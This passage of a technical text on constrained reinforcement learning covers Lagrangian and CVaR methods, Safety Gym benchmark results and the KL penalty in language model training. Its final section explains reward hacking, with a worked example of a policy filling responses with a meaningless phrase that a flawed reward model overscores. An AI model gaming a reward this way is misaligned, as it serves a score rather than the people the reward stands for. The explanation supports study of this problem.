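| Multiplier | Best response | Collisions per run | Above or below the limit | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | Always A | 0.05 | +0.03 | 12.5 |
| 12.5 | Always B | 0 | −0.02 | 10.5 |
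| 10.5 | Always B | 0 | −0.02 | 8.5 |
| 8.5 | Always A | 0.05 | +0.03 | 11.5 |
| 11.5 | Always B | 0 | −0.02 | 9.5 |

Two policies in five always take A, so the average over the cycle is exactly 0.02 collisions per run, but no single policy has that rate. An engineer who saves only the last policy gets either one that never collides or one that collides in 5% of runs, two and a half times the limit.

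A smaller step size keeps the multiplier λ closer to 10 but doesn't stop the alternation. Setting λ to exactly 10 doesn't help, because every mixture of the routes then scores 6.2, so maximising the score doesn't single out the mixture that meets the limit. The engineer can meet the limit on average by saving all five policies and drawing one at random before each run.

An entropy bonus also solves the problem in this example. At temperature 1, the best response to any multiplier is a mixture that changes smoothly with the multiplier. With the same step size, the multiplier settles at about 18 and the robot takes A in 40% of runs.

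Neural network policies usually change gradually instead of jumping to a best response, but they can still oscillate. On the two routes, the share of runs on A grows while λ is below 10, and λ grows while that share is above 40%. Each overshoots its right value because the other is still off when it gets there, so the two keep swinging like a pendulum without friction.

### PPO-Lagrangian and related algorithms

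PPO-Lagrangian combines this multiplier update with the PPO algorithm. It repeats four steps:

1. The program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records the rewards and costs.
2. It compares the average cost per episode with the limit and updates λ.
3. One critic estimates how much each action raised the return above the average for its state, and another does the same for the cost.
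4. PPO makes actions more likely if their estimated gain in return exceeds λ times their estimated extra cost.

*Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for constrained training, warns that results are sensitive to the initial multiplier and the step size. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may exceed the cost limit.

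SAC-Lagrangian applies the same idea to soft actor-critic. Like plain SAC, it suits a robot whose runs are expensive, while PPO-Lagrangian, like plain PPO, suits a fast simulator. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) notes that SAC-Lagrangian is prone to biased value estimates and that PPO-Lagrangian has more stable updates.

Stooke and colleagues addressed the oscillation in 2020 with an idea from control engineering, in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which makes it what engineers call an integral controller. Their method adds a proportional term and a derivative term:

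λ = max(0, K_P · (current excess) + K_I · (accumulated excess) + K_D · (latest rise in cost))

The proportional term raises the Lagrange multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls, which damps the oscillations. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. The engineer has to tune three coefficients instead of one.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, tries to meet the limit at every update. It approximates the return and the cost as linear functions of a small change in the policy, then takes the step with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. If no step qualifies, it ignores the return and reduces the cost. On the two routes, the cost is proportional to the share of runs on A, so CPO could move to 40% and stay there. In larger problems, the linear prediction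 can be wrong. CPO recalculates its weight on the cost from scratch at each update, so it can repeat the same error indefinitely, whereas the multiplier in a Lagrangian method keeps rising while the measured cost is over the limit.

### Control-based updates from 2026

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, change the multiplier update in two ways. Instead of enforcing the final limit from the start, they use a target that begins at the current cost and falls smoothly. If the cost starts at 60 and isn't yet changing, and the limit is 25, the target at time t is

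25 + 35 · (1 + kt) · e^(−kt)

Here k sets how fast the target falls. The target is 51 when kt = 1, 32 when kt = 3 and 26 when kt = 5. The method also keeps a running estimate of changes in the cost that the multiplier doesn't explain, such as those caused by noise or a shift in the policy, and corrects for them.

The paper reports that, in the best cases, violations became 74% less frequent and 89% smaller, and average costs fell by 67%. It also derives a minimum setting for the estimator that should keep training stable, but the formula requires bounds on how quickly the unexplained changes can vary, and an engineer would normally have to guess those bounds.

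*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the oscillation to the delay between a change in the policy and the multiplier's response. It adds a quadratic penalty, which responds immediately. In the two-route example, a penalty proportional to (J_c − d)² breaks the tie between mixtures at λ = 10, making taking A in 40% of runs the only best response.

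Their method also uses a neural network to compute a separate multiplier for each state. A single multiplier applies the same penalty everywhere, which can make a policy too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Raising the network's multiplier near a hazard can also raise it in safe states nearby, so the researchers train the network towards calculated target values instead of adjusting its weights directly by the constraint violation. They report that the method beat earlier ones on both safety and return.

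### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tasks for comparing constrained algorithms. A simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The robot is a simple point, a car or a four-legged walker called Doggo. Each of the nine combinations of robot and task has two constrained versions, the second with more hazards, for a total of 18 environments. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe path.

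Ray and his co-authors tested five algorithms with three seeds per environment. One was TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that limits the KL divergence between successive policies. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. A step with an unsafe contact incurred a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 25 per episode. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, and the Doggo robot trained for 100 million.

The table shows averages over all 18 environments as a fraction of the result for PPO, which ignored the cost. Excess cost is how far the trained policy's cost exceeded the limit.

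| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The two Lagrangian methods removed almost all the excess cost but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO kept much more of the return but exceeded the cost limit in nearly every environment. These failures contradicted the results in the original CPO paper, and Ray and colleagues attribute them to approximation errors in harder tasks. They tuned each algorithm by hand and left out a learned failure predictor used in the original CPO experiments, so CPO may be able to do better than it did here.

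The averages don't show how much the results differed between robots. TRPO-Lagrangian reached 57% of PPO's return with the point robot but only 5% with Doggo, where PPO-Lagrangian reached 0%. Doggo could learn to walk when there was no cost limit, and the simpler robots could learn to stay within one, but no algorithm trained Doggo to walk safely. A robot that does nothing useful can still satisfy its limit, so a low cost is a good result only if the return is also reasonable.

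### What the 2025 study found

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested the multiplier more systematically on a successor benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They used four of its navigation tasks and four tasks that limit a robot's speed. On each task, they first trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map how much return is available at each level of cost. They then compared the best fixed multiplier with the ordinary gradient update and the PID update. Each result is an average over ten seeds with 35 million steps of training, and the whole study took 2,480 runs.

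The table gives the return followed by the cost for the point robot's navigation tasks.

| Task and limit | Best fixed multiplier | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Circle, 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Button, 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
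| Button, 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push, 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| Push, 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |

Neither update was consistently better. At the limit of 10, the gradient update met the limit in all four tasks and PID in only one. At the limit of 25, PID met it in three tasks and the gradient update in one, although the gradient update exceeded it by 2% or less in two others. Even the fixed multiplier, which the researchers chose after seeing the results of the sweep, exceeded the limit in half of the cases.

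The largest violation was PID's cost of 27.5 in the Goal task, where the limit was 10. The researchers set the proportional and integral coefficients to 0.0001 and the derivative coefficient to 0. At these settings, an excess of 17.5 adds only 0.00175 to the accumulated part of the multiplier at each update, so the multiplier may have grown too slowly. The study is good evidence that PID needs tuning for each task and limit, but it didn't test PID with a working derivative term.

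Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 had almost no effect on the return in Circle but cut it from 22.8 to 6.6 in Goal with the gradient update. An algorithm's rank can therefore depend on which limit the experimenters chose. Operators setting a real limit face the same issue, and can use a rough map like the one from the fixed multipliers to see how much return they would lose at each limit.

Spoor and colleagues average the cost over the last 5% of training. If training alternates between policies, this average can meet the limit even when many of the individual policies break it, as in the cycle on the two routes.

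### How failure shows

Oscillation appears as repeated swings in a plot of the cost and the multiplier, with the multiplier peaking after the cost. A single average can hide these swings. Zhou and colleagues distinguish soft violation, in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones, from hard violation, which counts only the excesses. On the two routes, the soft violation over one cycle is 0 and the hard violation is 0.06. The soft measure suits a budget such as fuel, where using less today can offset using more tomorrow, but it makes less sense for injuries. In either case, engineers should measure the cost of the policy they will deploy (a later section covers how many runs that takes).

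If the limit is infeasible, the cost stays above it and the multiplier rises without levelling off. For example, if route B also caused collisions in 3% of runs, no policy could meet a limit of 0.02. With a step size of 100, the multiplier would rise by at least 1 at every update. Training would soon minimise collisions regardless of the reward, which may be the least harmful outcome but isn't what the operator asked for. Slow learning can look similar at first. An engineer can tell the two apart by training a policy on the cost alone and seeing how low the cost gets.

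A cost critic that underestimates is harder to notice. Suppose the critic predicts only half of the collisions on route A. If the program updates the multiplier from measured collisions, as PPO-Lagrangian does, the multiplier settles at 20 instead of 10 and the robot still meets the limit. But some methods that reuse old data also compare the critic's estimate with the limit, as *SGPC* (2026) does in its version of the Lagrangian. The robot can then take route A in 80% of runs and have 0.04 collisions per run, while the critic estimates 0.02.

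Soft actor-critic tends to overestimate returns because the policy drifts towards actions that the critic's errors make look good. Underestimates of cost are likely for the same reason, so with two cost critics, the cautious choice is the higher estimate.

A mismatch in discounting has the same effect. A robot that makes an unsafe contact in 2.5% of its steps has a total cost of 25 over 1,000 steps, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted cost is only about 2.5. If an engineer applied the limit of 25 to the discounted cost, the robot could make ten times as many unsafe contacts. The engineer would find either error by comparing the critic's predictions with the costs of fresh episodes, using the same discounting for both.

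### Violations during training

A training run that ends with a safe policy can still include many unsafe steps, which don't matter in a simulator but would on a real robot. In Safety Gym, a point robot that met the limit on average throughout its 10 million steps could still spend 250,000 steps in unsafe contact, and Doggo could spend 2.5 million. The Lagrangian methods reduced the total by about three quarters compared with PPO, but they couldn't eliminate it, because an algorithm that learns only from its own recent experience has to encounter hazards to learn about them. Zhang and colleagues even permit extra violations early in training, because they use a target that falls gradually to the limit.

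A robot can't avoid unsafe actions from the start without some prior knowledge of what is unsafe. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume a rough model of the environment with a known maximum error, and at least one policy whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin under every model within that error. Their algorithm draws several models consistent with the data so far and accepts only policies that meet the limit in all of them. As data accumulate, the models become more alike and the algorithm can accept less cautious policies. They prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof may require a very large number of models, but they found that far fewer worked in simulation and on a physical robot.

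Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, aim to avoid unsafe states altogether. They collect data with a policy that they assume stays in safe states, and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. The data-collecting policy is either taken from an existing controller or learned from safe recordings. The method's safety depends mostly on that assumption, and they acknowledge that a policy learned from recordings may still give some probability to unsafe behaviour. The method also limits what the robot can discover. If the data came from a controller that only took route B, the robot would never learn that it could earn 6.2 by using A within the limit.

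Exploration can weaken theoretical limits on constraint violation. Zhou and colleagues study problems in which the algorithm must also learn a compact description of the environment. Their bound on soft violation grows with the square root of the number of rounds, K, if it covers only the policies that the algorithm returns, but as K^(3/4) if it also covers the exploratory actions. Over 10,000 rounds, the second growth factor is ten times the first.

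### What the cost leaves out

A limit on expected cost covers only what the cost measures. In the easier version of Safety Gym's Goal task, the room contains a vase, but the cost doesn't count hitting it. A policy can therefore meet the limit and still knock the vase over in every episode. Updating the multiplier differently wouldn't prevent this, and the collisions wouldn't show up in the recorded cost.

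Critics argue that constrained methods only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that cost functions can be learned from human judgements, just as reward functions can, and Safe RLHF does this with language models. A learned cost can still miss harms that its training examples didn't include. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that a cost will transfer between tasks better than a reward, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building, but their experiments don't test this.

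A limit on the average cost ignores how the cost varies between episodes, even if the cost itself is accurate. A policy with a cost of 25 in every episode meets Safety Gym's limit, and so does one with a cost of 500 in one episode out of 20 and 0 in the rest. If the second policy is worse for the people nearby, the designer needs a limit on the worst episodes, such as a limit on the CVaR of the cost.

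## Limiting rare and severe costs

A limit on CVaR can exclude one policy and allow another with the same mean cost. Suppose one policy has a cost of 25 in every episode, while another has a cost of 250 in a tenth of its episodes and 0 in the rest. For costs, CVaR at 10% is the mean of the highest tenth. It is 25 for the first policy and 250 for the second, so only the first meets a CVaR limit of 25.

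A chance constraint instead limits the probability that the cost of an episode exceeds a threshold. The second policy violates a constraint that allows the cost to exceed 25 in at most 5% of episodes, but it satisfies one that allows 10%, however costly its bad episodes are.

The kind of limit makes no difference on the robot's two routes, because every collision has a cost of 1. CVaR at 10% equals half the share of runs that take route A, so a CVaR limit of 0.1 allows route A in 20% of runs. So does a limit of 1% on the collision probability or 0.01 on expected collisions.

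A limit on the mean can also enforce a chance constraint. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative cost exceeds a threshold is at most the mean cost divided by the threshold. A mean of at most 1.25 therefore guarantees that the cost exceeds 25 in no more than 5% of episodes. But this limit can be far stricter than necessary. A policy whose cost is always 25 never exceeds the threshold, but its mean is 20 times the limit.

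### One extra variable

To put a limit d on CVaR into a Lagrangian, Chow and colleagues use the cost version of the formula that replaces the quantile with a number t. If C is the total cost of an episode, the Lagrangian is

L(π, t, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · ( t + (1/τ) · E[max(C − t, 0)] − d )

Training adjusts the policy and t to raise L, and the multiplier λ to lower it. At the 10% level with t = 0, the estimate of CVaR inside the brackets is 250 for both of the policies above. Raising t to 25 lowers the estimate to 25 for the steady policy but leaves it at 250 for the other.

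The penalty for further cost now depends on how much cost has already accumulated in the episode. There is no penalty until the accumulated cost reaches t. After that, each additional unit of cost adds a penalty of λ/τ, which is 10λ at the 10% level. The policy can respond to this difference only if it receives the accumulated cost as input, so Chow and colleagues include it in the state.

Prashanth (2018), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, describes a similar method that updates its estimates after every episode. At the 10% level, one round works as follows:

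1. The program runs an episode and records its total cost C.
2. If C is at least t, the program raises t by nine small steps. Otherwise, it lowers t by one step. The two balance when a tenth of episodes cost at least t.
3. The estimate of CVaR moves towards t + 10 · max(C − t, 0).
4. The policy changes to improve its average performance. If C was above t, the program also makes the actions of that episode less likely, in proportion to λ · (C − t).
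5. The multiplier rises if the CVaR estimate is above the limit and falls if it is below.

The step sizes shrink at different rates, so that t settles fastest and the multiplier slowest.

As with other policy gradient methods for CVaR, most episodes provide no information about the tail. Importance sampling can help by making costly episodes more common and then correcting for their higher frequency. But the standard version requires the transition probabilities, which are unknown. Prashanth proposes a heuristic version that uses only the policy's action probabilities.

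### Why the guarantee is only local

Prashanth, like Chow and colleagues, proves that the proposed algorithms converge to a locally optimal policy, meaning that no small change would improve it. Chow and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, episodes that end within a fixed time, a policy that varies smoothly with its parameters, and at least one policy that stays strictly within the limit. Prashanth notes that finding the best policy overall is intractable even when the limit applies to variance, a simpler measure.

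A limit on CVaR also undermines the argument that there is no duality gap for expected costs. In that argument, an operator can mix two policies by tossing a coin before each episode. Suppose one policy always costs 10, and another costs 20 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Over the worst 10% of episodes, each has a CVaR of 10. If the operator uses each policy half the time, the worst 10% consists of 2.5% of episodes at 20 and 7.5% at 10, so CVaR rises to 12.5 and the mixture breaks a limit of 10 that each policy meets alone.

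Lee and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by applying CVaR to single steps instead of whole episodes. For any fixed t, their problem is an ordinary constrained decision process with modified rewards, so it has no duality gap if some policy stays strictly within the limits. They prove that their Lagrangian is exact if this condition holds for every t in an interval that contains the best value. Whether duality holds without the condition remains open.

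Their algorithm runs PPO for the current t and λ, then adjusts both. They prove that it converges to an approximately stationary point if each PPO run comes close enough to the best policy for the current values. With noisy gradients, their bound on the number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁸ for a tolerance ε, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 256.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on four navigation tasks with a point robot.

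| Task | Cost, PPO without a limit | Cost, CVaR limit | Reward, PPO without a limit | Reward, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The zeros are averages over only the last ten episodes. If one episode in four incurred a cost, ten episodes in a row without a cost would still occur about 6% of the time. The two policies with a mean cost of 25 also score the same on the per-step measure if each unsafe step costs 1, because both are unsafe in the same share of steps. These results show that a strict limit can eliminate most harm, but not that the method controls rare, severe episodes.

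*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) also combines PPO with a CVaR limit, but applies the limit to the return of whole episodes. The paper reports that the resulting policies cope with disturbed observations and dynamics better than the baselines do in simulated control tasks. However, the algorithm changes the limit during training according to recent returns, so an operator can't use it to enforce a limit chosen beforehand.

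### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), by Yang and colleagues, combines a distributional cost critic, a limit on CVaR and an entropy bonus. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe its main components. Training follows the steps of soft actor-critic, with these additions:

1. The program stores the cost of each transition as well as the reward.
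2. Another critic learns the quantiles of the future cost. Each target is the cost just incurred plus γ times a quantile for the next state and action.
3. The program averages the highest quantiles to estimate the CVaR of the cost of each action.
4. Besides the return and the entropy bonus, the policy's objective includes a charge of λ times the estimated CVaR.
5. The program adjusts λ to meet the cost limit while it adjusts the temperature to meet the target entropy.

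On the two routes, CVaR at 10% is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. With a limit of 0.1 and a fixed temperature of 1, the multiplier settles at about 3.8 and the robot takes A in 20% of runs, as it should. At temperature 10, the multiplier must reach about 29 to produce the same policy.

### Conflicts between the parts

With automatic tuning, the two multipliers can push the policy in opposite directions. Suppose the target entropy is 0.6. To reach it, the robot must take A in between 29% and 71% of runs, but the cost limit allows at most 20%. If the robot takes A in 25% of runs, the entropy is too low and the CVaR is too high, so the temperature and the cost multiplier both rise. They can keep rising indefinitely while the policy violates both constraints. In a plot of the cost multiplier, the cost limit then appears impossible to meet, although the robot could easily meet it by taking route B. Lowering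 the target entropy resolves the conflict.

With continuous actions, a more random policy must also stay farther from a hazard. Suppose a robot drives beside a forbidden strip and its sideways position varies with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. To stay out of the strip in at least 99% of passes, it must aim 23 centimetres away from the edge. If the entropy bonus doubles the standard deviation, the distance grows to 47 centimetres, and the robot may no longer fit through a narrow passage. Once an engineer removes the randomness after training, most of that distance is unnecessary.

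The way WCSAC uses its critic causes two more problems. Chow and colleagues limit the total cost of an episode from its start, while WCSAC limits the CVaR of the cost still to come. A robot that has already incurred a cost of 20 under a limit of 25 can therefore plan as if it still had the full 25 left. WCSAC also compares the limit with its cost critic's estimate, so an underestimate like the one in Prasad's corridor could hide a violation.

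### When pessimism stops exploration

A cautious learner may overestimate the cost of an unfamiliar safe option, avoid it, and so collect too little data to correct the estimate. McCarthy and colleagues showed this in a small maze with two paths to a goal. The short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present, and the long path always has a cost of 4. The cost limit is 5, and the cautious agents apply it to CVaR at 5%.

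With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path has a mean cost of 4.7, so it meets an expected-cost limit of 5. But its CVaR at 5% is 20, so a cautious agent should take the long path. Soft actor-critic with an ordinary expected-cost limit took the short path in every run. WCSAC often took neither path and never reached the goal.

McCarthy and colleagues' remedy, ORAC, keeps the risk-averse training of WCSAC but collects data with a separate, more exploratory policy. This policy shifts each action to raise an optimistic estimate of the return and lower an optimistic estimate of the cost. The return estimate is the average of two critics plus a multiple of their disagreement. For the cost, ORAC subtracts a multiple of the disagreement between several critics from each quantile, then computes CVaR from the results. This encourages the agent to try actions whose returns and costs it hasn't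 yet learned well, while CVaR still accounts for the risk of high costs from randomness in the environment.

ORAC also lowers the weight on cost when the estimated CVaR is below the limit and raises it when the estimate is above the limit. A bound on the KL divergence keeps the exploratory policy close to the learned one, and this bound shrinks to zero by the end of training.

| Probability of a guard | WCSAC, runs that found the long path | ORAC, runs that found the long path | WCSAC, average steps | ORAC, average steps |
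|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 100% | 308,000 | 230,000 |
| 10% | 30% | 80% | 425,000 | 263,000 |

Each percentage comes from ten runs, and the averages count a failed run as 500,000 steps. ORAC did better in both settings, but the maze's design also helped it. The researchers had added a small reward on the way to the long path because agents in early experiments didn't explore that path enough.

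The advantage was smaller in two tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The table gives the reward followed by the CVaR of the cost, which had a limit of 10.

| Task and CVaR level | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, 50% | 33.8 / 8.7 | 34.2 / 8.9 |
| Goal, 25% | 32.1 / 10.6 | 32.8 / 10.0 |
| Button, 50% | 14.2 / 11.9 | 13.9 / 9.6 |
| Button, 25% | 10.1 / 11.4 | 11.2 / 12.7 |

ORAC exceeded the limit in one case and WCSAC in three, but every difference between them is within the reported variation. WCSAC differs much more clearly from the expected-cost version of soft actor-critic, which had mean costs of 15.5 in Goal and 19.7 in Button, compared with 3.9 to 6.7 for WCSAC. The expected-cost version therefore exceeded even its own weaker limit.

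In a third test, an agent controlled a building's energy use during random power cuts. The two cautious agents, WCSAC and ORAC, scored −1,418 and −1,299, much lower than the expected-cost agent's −606. But only they kept CVaR at the 5% level under the limit of 720, with values of about 700 compared with 861 for the expected-cost agent.

McCarthy and colleagues replaced WCSAC's CVaR calculation with a linear approximation for Safety-Gymnasium and the building, because the original can fail to converge on complex tasks. They kept the original for the maze, because the approximation never found the solution there. They also say that neither ORAC nor WCSAC guarantees safety during training.

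### Penalising only the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the average amount by which the cost of an episode exceeds a budget b:

E[max(C − b, 0)] ≤ 0

The average excess over the budget b is the expectation term in the CVaR formula with t set to b. A policy with an average excess of e therefore has a CVaR at 10% of at most b + 10e.

The UCP algorithm also combines soft actor-critic, quantile critics and a cost multiplier. Unlike WCSAC, it includes the accumulated cost minus the budget in the state, so the policy can take into account how much of the budget remains. It also updates the multiplier from the costs of fresh episodes, so an error in the critic doesn't directly hide a violation. Training uses random budgets, and a network learns the multiplier for each one, so an operator can choose the budget after training.

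The excess is never negative, so no policy can bring its average below zero, and the multiplier would never fall. Moghimi and Ávila Pires solve this by allowing a small tolerance, so that the multiplier falls whenever the average excess is below that tolerance.

They compared versions of the algorithm on CarGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a car must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Each row is an average over five training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes, with a budget of 25.

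| Limit and budget in training | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess, random budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Mean, random budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess, budget of 25 | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Mean, budget of 25 | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |

All four versions kept the average cost within the limit of 25, but about a third of episodes went over budget when the limit applied to the mean. With random budgets, penalising the excess cut this share by three quarters and reduced the return by only 0.7. CVaR at 10% works out at about 31 for this version, compared with at least 46 for the version with random budgets and a mean limit.

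The loss of return looks small partly because random budgets weakened the agent used for comparison, which had a mean limit. Compared with the best agent with a mean limit, the agent with the excess penalty earned 3.5 points less return with random budgets and 6.7 points less with a fixed one. An operator who knows the budget in advance and cares most about avoiding overruns might still prefer the fixed version, which exceeded the budget in only seven episodes per thousand.

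The method can also set a separate budget for each kind of harm. In a harder version of the task, with budgets of 15 each for hazards, touching vases and moving vases, it achieved a return of 14.2 with a total cost of 12.5. With a single combined budget, it achieved a return of 12.5 with a cost of 17.2.

Theory supports only part of the algorithm. For a fixed multiplier, dynamic programming can find the best policy if the state includes a discounted record of past cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires used an undiscounted record because it worked much better. They have not proved that the full algorithm finds the best policy within the limit, and they name the lack of theoretical analysis as a key limitation.

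### Certifying a probability

Stronger guarantees exist for chance constraints in small problems. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, calculate an upper bound on the probability that a policy exceeds its budget. If b is the remaining budget and h the current step, the violation probability satisfies

q(s, b, h) = Σ over s′ of P(s′|s, a) · q(s′, b − charge, h + 1)

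At the final step, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. The program rounds the initial budget down and each charge up, so rounding can only overstate the risk. It also reserves some budget for costs after the final step.

Because the transition probabilities are unknown, the program uses the worst ones that are still plausible given the data. These can give a positive probability to outcomes it has never observed, which makes the method useful when a robot has had no collisions. For the two routes at 95% confidence, the calculation must allow for a collision probability on route A of up to 29% after 20 runs without a collision, 8% after 100 and 1% after 1,000.

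Lu and Yi prove that, with enough samples, their algorithm returns a policy that meets the original chance constraint with high probability. Its return is close to that of the best policy that beats the limit by a margin ρ in the rounded calculation. For an allowed loss of return ε, the number of samples needed for each state and action is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²)

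They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. The first term is what learning a good policy usually requires without any constraint, and the second is what is needed to certify safety near the limit. Halving the margin quadruples the second term.

The proof assumes a finite problem in which each action has only a few possible next states, and a simulator that can sample every action in every state. It covers deterministic policies and assumes a planner that can solve the constrained problem once the program has the data. Solving it could still take an impractical amount of computation.

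Lu and Yi tested the algorithm on a simulated power grid with a battery. The policy had to keep the probability of overloads exceeding a threshold to at most 15%. With 5,000 samples per state and action, the algorithm found the best policy in all 60 trials. A baseline that used Markov's inequality to limit the expected cost returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. With a million samples, its return was 4.455, compared with 4.464 for the best policy. The algorithm therefore needed far less data than the baseline, but increased the return by only about 0.2%.

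For problems without a model, Lu and Yi use a policy gradient that treats the violation probability as a constraint. They prove only that it approaches a stationary point on average, under assumptions that include smoothness and a starting policy that already meets a tightened limit. The safety guarantee comes from a separate test on fresh episodes. The program accepts the policy if the measured violation rate plus half the margin is within the limit, and otherwise reports that the problem is unresolved. With one constraint, a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the test takes about 74,000 episodes.

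## Keeping a language model close to a reference model

A language model writes its response to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the state and action together determine the next state. The reward often comes only at the end of the response. It may come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. For maths problems and other questions with known answers, a program can check the response instead.

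Before this training starts, the model can already write fluently and answer many questions. Training on the reward alone can damage these abilities if doing so raises the reward. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy.

### The KL penalty

For a prompt x and a response y with reward r(x, y), training maximises

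E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ over responses y of π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The weight β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat, the unit of divergence. Because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the penalty splits into one term per token, β · (log π − log π_ref). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which adds the reward model's score at the end of the response and subtracts the penalty term at each token.

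The best policy follows from the same steps as for the entropy bonus, with each response now weighted by its reference probability:

V = β · log Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

p*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − V)/β)

The best policy, p*, therefore multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

If the reference gives each of n responses the same probability, KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals log n − H(π). An entropy bonus is therefore equivalent, up to a constant, to a KL penalty for moving away from choosing uniformly at random.

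Any other reference brings its own preferences. The table applies the formula to the robot's two routes.

| Reference takes route A | KL weight | Trained robot takes route A | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 15% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1 | 62% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 1 | 94% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 94% | 4.7% |

A has the higher reward in every row. In the first row, the robot is cautious only because the reference was. In the last row, the penalty is weaker, so the reward outweighs that caution.

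A program can't sum over all possible responses, so it estimates the divergence from the tokens it samples. Murphy reports that many projects use the estimate ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is π_ref/π for the sampled token. (Murphy inverts this ratio, but the estimate is correct on average only in the form given here.) The estimate is never negative and varies little, but differentiating it directly gives a biased gradient. Training then follows the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which mainly penalises the policy for losing behaviour that is common in the reference, and penalises it much less for adding new behaviour. For example, if a phrase appears in one in a million of the reference's responses but in 10% of the policy's, the intended penalty is 1.06 nats, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) is only 0.11. Murphy cites two papers that recommend (log ρ)²/2 instead, which avoids this problem.

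### How the penalty limits reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring highly on a flawed reward without having the quality that the reward should measure. A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses grow less like those in the set. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the scores are still accurate.

How well this works depends on β, as the formula for the best policy shows. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives 5 extra points to responses containing a meaningless phrase, which appears in one in a million of the reference model's responses. At β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by e⁵, about 148, so it still appears in fewer than one response in 6,000. At β = 0.25, the factor is e²⁰ and the phrase appears in 99.8% of responses. The phrase appears in about half of responses at β =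 0.36, where 5/β equals the natural logarithm of a million.

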